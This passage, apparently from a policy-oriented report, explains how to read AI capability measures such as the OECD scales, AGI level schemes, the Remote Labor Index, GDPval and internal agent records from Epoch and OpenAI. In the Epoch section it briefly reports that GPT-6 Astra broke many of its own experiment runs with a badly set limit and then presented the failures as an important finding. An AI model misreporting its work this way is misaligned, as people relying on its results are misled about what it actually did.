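METR's tasks come mostly from software work, but officials also ask broader questions, such as whether AI can reason, remember or do manual work. Several groups have tried to answer these questions with scales that sort AI systems into a few levels by comparing them with people. A minister can remember a level from one to five without knowing statistics. The hard part is deciding what each level means and which people to compare the systems with.

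### The OECD's nine scales

The most detailed set of scales for policymakers comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In June 2025 it published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that cover human abilities from language to handling objects. The OECD expects to revise this beta version. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and a system at level 5 would match every aspect of the human ability.

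The work took five years. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, according to the OECD. The experts used test results where available and their own judgement otherwise. They examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600 for the vision scale, but had no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. The evidence for the same rating can therefore be much stronger on one scale than on another.

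The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. The weaknesses in the table summarise the OECD experts' comments.

| Ability | Level (of 5) | Main weaknesses in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Poor analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception; chatbots lack a body and a sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too error-prone on problems in everyday language |
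| Creativity | 3 | Little ability to assess its own work or adapt to changing settings |
| Metacognition (knowing what one knows) and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from experience during use |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Trouble with clutter and varied objects |
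| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

To be rated at a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the ability described at that level, so one-off successes don't count. For example, the experts found a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities but kept the rating at 3 because those systems did not perform reliably enough. They were more generous with language models, which they rated 3 despite placing them on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. Elsewhere in the publication, the OECD says that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. Under that stricter rule, the language rating would probably have been 2.

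Nobody measured the distance between levels, so a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that AI has 60% of the human ability. All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD says is an indirect result of the scales' design. The experts put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top.

The ratings also describe different AI systems. The 3 for creativity is for AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess and Go, and OECD's *From PISA to AI* attributes the 2 for problem solving to older software that follows explicit logical rules. Language models got only 2 for creativity and 1 for problem solving, so someone who reads the table as a description of ChatGPT will overrate it on both.

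### Testing a level description on GPT-6 Astra

On the OECD's scale for problem solving, AI systems at level 2 can solve problems in fields such as mathematics, medicine and engineering, but only when someone has already put the problem in the field's technical terms. Systems at level 3 "can handle problems described in everyday language, translating informal descriptions into structured models". Level 3 also includes reasoning about people's intentions and making ethical decisions.

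GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 and its disproof of Erdős's conjecture from 1931 are both evidence for level 2, because the problems are stated in mathematical language. The scale ranks problems largely by how they are stated and how much social understanding they require, so a mathematical problem that experts failed to solve for decades can rank below a school word problem.

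Astra almost certainly meets the mathematical part of level 3, since much older models already solved most grade-school word problems. In 2024 the experts judged language models too brittle for level 3 because the models invented facts. That objection is weaker now but still applies, since many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested did worse on reworded instructions. The ethical part is harder to test because people disagree about which decisions are right. Astra probably belongs at level 3, and it is well past the level 1 that the experts gave language models in 2024.

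Placing one system on one scale took several paragraphs of evidence, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with the result. The scales give officials a shared vocabulary for discussing such disagreements, but can't settle them the way an answer key settles whether a test answer is correct. The OECD calls the indicators too broad for evaluating specific AI applications and recommends them for spotting larger shifts in work and education.

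### From abilities to occupations

To see which jobs AI might affect, the OECD proposed estimating the level a job requires on each scale and comparing it with AI's rating. In its example, a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils' needs requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's ratings on those scales were lower, at 3, 2 and 2 respectively. The OECD called these early judgements tentative.

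*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD, May 2026) uses an "AI Capability Gap index" to compare AI's capabilities with the requirements of a wide range of occupations. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to what the job requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) puts the number of occupations at about 900 and gives results for several groups.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
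|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers scored at or near zero on the index. InvestmentNews opened its article by saying that much of the clerical workforce faces displacement risk "now". That opening is hype by the article's own standard, because InvestmentNews later explains that the index measures potential exposure and does not forecast job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what employers and societies choose to do.

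A gap of zero also doesn't mean that an employer could buy a system to do the job, because the ratings combine the strengths of chatbots, planning software, cameras and robots. The OECD warns that abilities from narrow applications may be hard to integrate into one general system.

A job can have a small total gap even when AI can't do it. Suppose a kitchen job needs level 4 in manipulation, where AI is at level 2, and AI meets all the job's other requirements. If the index adds up the shortfalls, the job's gap is 2, which is smaller than the average for sales. But no robot at level 2 could do the work, because the job depends on manipulation.

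Other exposure measures give different results. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labour agency, reports that results vary widely with the method and that recent measures based on AI capabilities find high exposure in jobs with more "brain work", including analytical and managerial ones. The OECD agrees about administrative jobs, but it rates AI as closer to being able to do production and kitchen work than legal work. An official who sees only one ranking could easily mistake a result of the method for a fact about the labour market.

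The results are also sensitive to the ratings. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management. The OECD had planned to first update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, but in June 2026 the web page of its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project presented the new exposure measure without revised ratings. If the measure relies on the November 2024 ratings, some of that one-level rise has probably already happened, at least in problem solving.

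### "Levels of AGI"

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Their paper, "Levels of AGI", rates a system by how well it performs and how broad its abilities are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reproduce its performance thresholds.

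| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid that lists Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots available when they wrote as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. The grid helps explain how a computer can beat every human at chess but be useless at everything else.

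Percentile ratings depend on the comparison group, even though they look more precise than the OECD's descriptions. GPT-4's bar exam score would rate as "Expert" among February test-takers in Illinois, but just below "Competent" among people who had passed. "Skilled adults" sounds more like the second group, but the term is too vague to be sure.

The breadth requirement causes a bigger problem. "Competent AGI" requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so a system can be far better than people at many tasks and still miss the level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. A reader told that a system is "Emerging", a level defined by comparison with an unskilled person, would not expect it to prove new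 theorems. *Defining AI Agents* reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected that the grid treats breadth as either narrow or general and proposed five grades instead.

Google DeepMind has since moved towards a more detailed description in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, 2026). The paper divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same private tests under the same conditions, then reporting the share of people that a system outperforms on each faculty.

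The new human baseline is adults with at least a secondary education, a much less demanding comparison than skilled adults. A system could be better at mathematics than most school leavers but worse than most engineers, so "above the human median" could describe quite different abilities under the 2023 and 2026 designs. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only for invented systems, because there are still no good tests for faculties such as attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that a profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

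### How a total hides a zero

A third design does score real systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its mental abilities. Its 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' model of human intelligence based on more than a century of research on mental tests. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

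| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to AGI. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether in this assessment. The remaining 43 points are mostly in other abilities, and the table doesn't show how hard they will be to gain.

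GPT-5 also scored zero for storing long-term memories, which the total doesn't show. The tests include recalling a story after a delay and applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder. In ordinary use, people work around this weakness by giving the model long documents to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become impractical for work that builds up over days or weeks. They acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, although the only scores in their abstract are totals.

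Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Two alternatives are to report only the lowest score or to use the geometric mean. For ten abilities, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The table below applies these formulas to GPT-5's published profile and to an imaginary version that scores three out of ten for memory storage.

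| Formula | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with better memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The average barely rises after an improvement that could matter a great deal to users. The geometric mean is too sensitive. It gives GPT-5 a score no higher than that of a system that can do nothing, then jumps to 54% after one modest improvement.

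Fourati avoids the zero by replacing it with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, starting from a slightly higher average of 58%. But the result depends largely on the number chosen. Because the formula takes a tenth root, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. Fourati's preferred measure blends a range of formulas, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati notes that these figures are closer to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests than the plain averages are. The match could easily be a coincidence, since it involves only two models and a few tests.

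Reporting the lowest score is simpler, but the result depends on how researchers divide up the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it. Without any change to the model, its lowest score would have risen from zero to 20%, and its average, now taken over nine equally weighted abilities, from 57% to 61%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole approach, noting that the researchers took the list of abilities from an established theory but had to choose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores themselves. It adds that the definition does not state whether a system may rely on prompting to reach the required performance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings would be reasonable and that different graders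 could reach different scores.

The profile is better than any of these formulas for most readers, and it can be short. An adviser could write: "In a 2025 assessment, GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics at the level of a well-educated adult. It got none for remembering new information over time." Unlike "57%", this would help an office decide what to use the model for.

### Levels defined by harm

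AI companies also use scales in their risk policies, but these define levels by the harm a system could help someone cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a "High" level for systems that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for systems that could create new ones. A system can reach such a level without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define "pandemic AI" as AI that can create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and note that such AI could arrive before AGI. Each level requires certain safeguards, which a company may apply as a precaution before it knows whether a system has the capability. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological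 or similar weapons, but it could not rule this out. A headline saying that the model "can help build bioweapons" would have overstated what Anthropic knew.

### Is a human yardstick a good idea?

The OECD argues that human abilities are a stable standard for measuring AI because they change little over time, while AI soon reaches the top scores on ordinary benchmarks. One such benchmark, FrontierMath Tier 4, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Human abilities are also easier to understand than 166 points on Epoch's index, because people know from experience what it means to remember a conversation or handle a fragile object.

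Only the top of an OECD scale is as stable as human ability. The lower levels follow the order in which experts expected AI to advance, which may not be the actual order. On the creativity scale, for example, winning video games with unexpected strategies is a level 3 task, and writing a funny, personal and appropriate wedding speech is a level 4 task. A chatbot may well write a decent wedding speech but play the games very badly. The top of the scale is not entirely fixed either, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, as the OECD acknowledges.

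Familiarity can also mislead readers by encouraging them to expect a jagged system's skills to come in the same combinations as a person's. The OECD scale for knowledge, learning and memory reflects the same assumption. It lists scientific research as a task for level 5, where systems adapt in real time and have human-like mental flexibility. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was scientific research, but it is not evidence that the system behind it has those abilities. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI systems have cognitive processes that people lack. A scale built only from human abilities would miss those processes.

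Expert ratings also go out of date quickly. The OECD's were seven months old on publication and, according to its blog post, the OECD left newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, for the next edition. By December 2026 the ratings were two years old. Writing "OECD experts put AI at level 2 for problem solving" without the date now ignores two years of progress, even if the experts were right at the time. Old ratings can stay influential for years. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that a set of job exposure scores from 2023 had become a central source in debates about the future of work.

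Some of the top levels raise a different problem because they describe an inner life as well as performance. At level 5 for creativity, the OECD expects AI to have "intentionality, authenticity and full agency" and to act on "its intrinsic goals". At level 5 for social interaction, it expects "deep emotional understanding". The experts also drafted an indicator for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the beta release. Readers could easily conclude that a system with a high rating has feelings, or that one without feelings can never perform at the top level, but no test of performance supports either conclusion.

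"Levels of AGI" avoids much of this by rating what a system achieves rather than how. The OECD could do the same with its level 5 for creativity by requiring that a system start new projects without being asked, revise them after criticism, and produce work that independent judges rank with that of leading artists. People could check all of this without first agreeing on whether a machine can have goals of its own.

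## Tests on paid work and records from workplaces

Most readers want to know whether an AI system can do work that people are now paid to do, which no index or scale measures directly. Some researchers test this by giving AI systems real paid projects and asking people to judge the results. Some companies publish records of how AI performs in daily use. These findings are easy to put into ordinary words but also easy to misquote, because they depend on who chose the tasks and what counted as success.

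### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that human freelancers had completed. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio editing and data analysis. An AI agent has to finish each project without help, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main result, the "automation rate", as the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

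| Date | Best automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Anthropic published the latest figure when it launched Claude Fable 5.2, which it ran at high effort. Anthropic's table gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a client who used either model would have got about half as many acceptable projects as one who used Claude Fable 5.2.

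The first result produced some dismissive headlines. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". The best agent did fail 97.5% of the projects in this test, but the headline extends the result to remote work in general. In January 2026, The Washington Post (2026) quoted Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, as saying that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy". That was a fair reading of the October results. By the summer the best rate had risen sixfold, but Epoch AI's undated guide to the test, *Remote Labor Index*, put current scores "in the low single-digit percentages".

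"AI can now do 41% of freelance work" would overstate the result, because the projects are self-contained and leave out the work freelancers do in conversation with clients. The rate also counts a small logo and a large building design equally. Scale AI gives a median project length of about 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. But The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value at $144,000, or $600 per project on average, so a minority of expensive projects account for much of that value. If agents mostly succeed on the cheaper projects, their share of the value is well below 41%.

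Clients also don't know in advance which projects the agent will get right. If a client tries the agent on ten projects worth $200 each, about four results will be acceptable, which saves at most $800 of the $2,000. The client still has to pay for the agent and inspect all ten results, including the six that freelancers must then redo.

### GDPval

AI systems have scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests professional work, than on the Remote Labor Index. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat a human professional in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. OpenAI has since reported GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

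GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some come with dozens of reference files. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They consider style and format as well as correctness, and two experts agree on the better piece only about 71% of the time.

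The two tests differ mainly in the kind of work they require. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides from complete instructions. Many Remote Labor Index projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, often in several files that have to work together. Of the first agents' failures on those projects, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete work. In autumn 2025, AI could therefore often match professionals on GDPval while failing nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A briefing that cited only one of these results would have misled its readers.

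A score of 83% means that graders judged the AI's document to be as good as one professional's, or better, in 83 of 100 comparisons. Ties count as successes, so a system that tied every time would score 100%. The score does not mean that AI can do 83% of a nurse's job, because most of that job isn't writing documents. OpenAI designed the test and reports its own models' scores, which is a reason for caution, although a competitor's model ranked first when the test launched.

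Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy because AI's impact is so uneven. Their rival benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's is better for a labour ministry, which needs to know about common jobs.

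### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. In the October round, six models each got 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

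Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Every result would have needed revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

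A model can have a high average score even when most of its work contains a mistake. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its average score will be 95%, but it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The average therefore overstates how well the model can work without supervision. But in practice a colleague can often fix a small mistake in minutes, so the model is more useful than its share of perfect reports would suggest.

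*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on a new round of tests with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

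"AI failed every task at Epoch" is accurate for this test but leaves out how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep dropping tasks that AI can do, models will always seem to fail the test, even while they take over more of Epoch's work. The trial also covers only one small research organisation, whose staff wrote the standard and did the grading. It is good evidence about that kind of work but weak evidence about accountancy or customer service.

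### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents every day, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and types. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

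Success also varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model learns) but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hyped | "AI now does almost half of OpenAI's research." |
| Dismissive | "OpenAI's own agents still fail at most research tasks." |
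| Complete | "OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. The 46% was double the figure for March, but staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over." |

The hyped version presents a share of delegated tasks of one length as a share of all research. The dismissive version omits that agents had doubled their success rate in seven months, and it counts every task that needed some human help as a failure. OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access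 to the best agents. The respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but in interviews they also complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop".

News coverage introduced other errors. The headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents "stumble on core software engineering", but the 25% is for one specialised kind of programming. The article's summary line also describes researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day" on agents. That amount is the 90th percentile, so a tenth of the researchers used more, and it is based on OpenAI's list prices, which the company does not pay itself.

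The estimates also depend on who decides whether an agent succeeded. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title published on 6 September, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates were too high. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with people stepping in, because an intern works under direction. But a reader told only that the system "can do tasks of a few days" wouldn't know how much direction it needs or how often it fails.

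### Who picks the tasks?

Staff give agents the tasks that seem suitable and keep others for themselves, so OpenAI's 46% doesn't measure how agents would do on the tasks that staff kept.

The success rate can also change because people delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. In an invented example, agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. Staff then learn what the agents are good at, and the routine share rises to 72%, which brings the overall rate to 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%. The success rate has doubled, as OpenAI's did, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

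OpenAI's agents almost certainly improved between March and October, since newer models also did much better on tests with fixed tasks. But we can't tell from the company's records how much of the doubling came from better agents. OpenAI itself warned readers about this, and EconoTimes and The Rundown AI repeated the warning.

Success rates can also hide progress, because people may give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. OpenAI groups tasks into time bands, so these long tasks don't lower the two-to-four-hour figure, but tasks within a band can still become harder.

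To separate the two effects, a company could give each new model the same set of old tasks, or have agents try randomly chosen tasks before staff decide what to delegate. Without such a check, "agents succeeded twice as often at the tasks staff gave them" is a safer claim than "agents became twice as good".

The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Longer tasks count for more in the figure, which is based partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate, to show that OpenAI's agents are ahead.

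### Benchmark hours and office hours

Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to challenge the best-known charts of AI progress. Those charts use the time horizon, a measure of task length that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Naam uses the horizon at an 80% success rate and estimates it for recent models from their scores on Epoch's index. The estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's data, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one from Google's, about 9 minutes.

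These ratios are high partly because they compare the best models with the ones in the companies' data. When Naam uses benchmark estimates for those same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are the fairer figures to quote.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports the small numbers. Suppose the tasks in the two time bands typically take three and six hours. A curve of METR's type that passes through 46% at three hours and 35% at six would be at 50% at about 2 hours 20 minutes and at 80% at about 17 minutes. The 17-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although two points aren't enough to test whether the curve has the right shape.

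The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of 80% success. At 50%, METR's tests reportedly gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week. If that is 40 hours, it is about 17 times the internal figure, compared with 133 times at 80%. In the internal data, the success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, so agents complete many long tasks but also fail many short ones.

One of the three objections that Naam's post answers is that Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure. Converting index points into hours adds error, and METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. But even if the benchmark horizons were ten times too long, they would still be more than three times as long as the internal ones.

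Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain why the same OpenAI models have much longer horizons on benchmarks than at work, but it could mean that Naam underestimates how fast the leading company is progressing. METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn and found that its models' scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls the secrecy "irresponsible", and it prevents outsiders from settling the question.

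The objection about impossible tasks could matter most. At work, people sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information or computer access provided, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that alone would cut the 80% horizon by more than half. If 15% are impossible, the cut would be more than four fifths, and if more than 20% are, no agent could reach 80%. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's ratio, though probably not all of it.

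Interruptions may also widen the gap. In a benchmark, an agent works until it finishes or runs out of time. A researcher who sees an agent going slightly wrong will often correct it immediately, so the task doesn't count as completed without help, even if the agent would have recovered.

Much of the gap is probably real, for reasons that Epoch's Anson Ho gave a year and a half earlier. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Ho cited the narrow range of METR's tasks and the low success rate, and added that a good reply depends on earlier conversations and on what the sender wants, which the AI often doesn't know.

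Naam goes too far in calling the charts wrong, since they mislead only people who use them to decide which work an office can hand over to AI. A policymaker could use both kinds of evidence by saying, "The best AI agents succeed about half the time at self-contained software tasks that a computer can check and that take an expert a week. On the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, they succeed about half the time at work that takes two or three hours."

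### The 19% slowdown

METR avoided the delegation problem in its 2025 trial with experienced programmers by choosing at random which tasks they could do with AI. AI made them 19% slower, and the random choice makes that finding sound for the people and tools involved. The programmers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and the projects typically had more than a million lines of code. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Before starting, they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%.

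The 19% slowdown is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The study measured how AI affected people's speed, not what the AI could do alone. A tool that can solve many tasks can still slow down an expert who has to read and correct its work.

Programmers withheld some tasks from METR's follow-up, probably the ones on which AI helped most, so the results make AI look worse than it is across all work. OpenAI's records are biased in the opposite direction, because its staff can give agents the tasks that suit them best.

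About 20 months separate the tools of spring 2025 from those of December 2026. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models would have grown more than twentyfold in that period. The 19% was therefore measured with tools that few professionals would choose today, though the growth in time horizon doesn't show how much faster programmers now work.

### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

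In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

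The report describes the result in several ways. According to its summary, 95% of organisations were "getting zero return", and 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value". These claims differ, because a pilot that saves $50,000 makes a return without extracting millions. The report's more detailed figures suggest a third reading.

| Stage | General chatbots such as ChatGPT | Task-specific AI systems |
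|---|---|---|
| Organisations that investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Organisations that put them into successful use | 40% | 5% |

The 5% in the last column is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific system. Among those that did, 5 out of 20, or 25%, succeeded. For general chatbots, the success rate was 40 out of 50, or 80%. The failure rates calculated from the report's table are therefore 75% for task-specific systems and 20% for general chatbots, neither of which is close to 95%.

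The report also used a strict definition of success and measured it loosely. A task-specific system counted as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts, and they called their figures only "directionally accurate". Project NANDA, which published the report, develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends systems that learn and remember. The publisher therefore had an interest in the conclusion that existing tools fall short.

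The figures can still support a useful warning, because many companies clearly struggled to turn AI purchases into profits in the first half of 2025. But a pilot can fail because staff ignore the tool, the data are disorganised or the manager who wanted it leaves, so the 95% figure is not evidence about what AI can do. Even a claim about business results should use a different number. A fair summary would be: "In an informal survey in early 2025, about a quarter of the organisations that had piloted a task-specific AI system reported lasting success with it."

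### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the longest public records of an AI system working without a person at the controls. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

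This figure accounts for the miles on which nothing happened, unlike a video of a smooth ride or a viral clip of a stuck car. Waymo calculated it and has an interest in the result, so the choice of "comparable" drivers deserves attention. A comparison with all American driving would be unfair because Waymo operates in certain cities, while national figures include crashes by drunk teenagers on unlit country roads.

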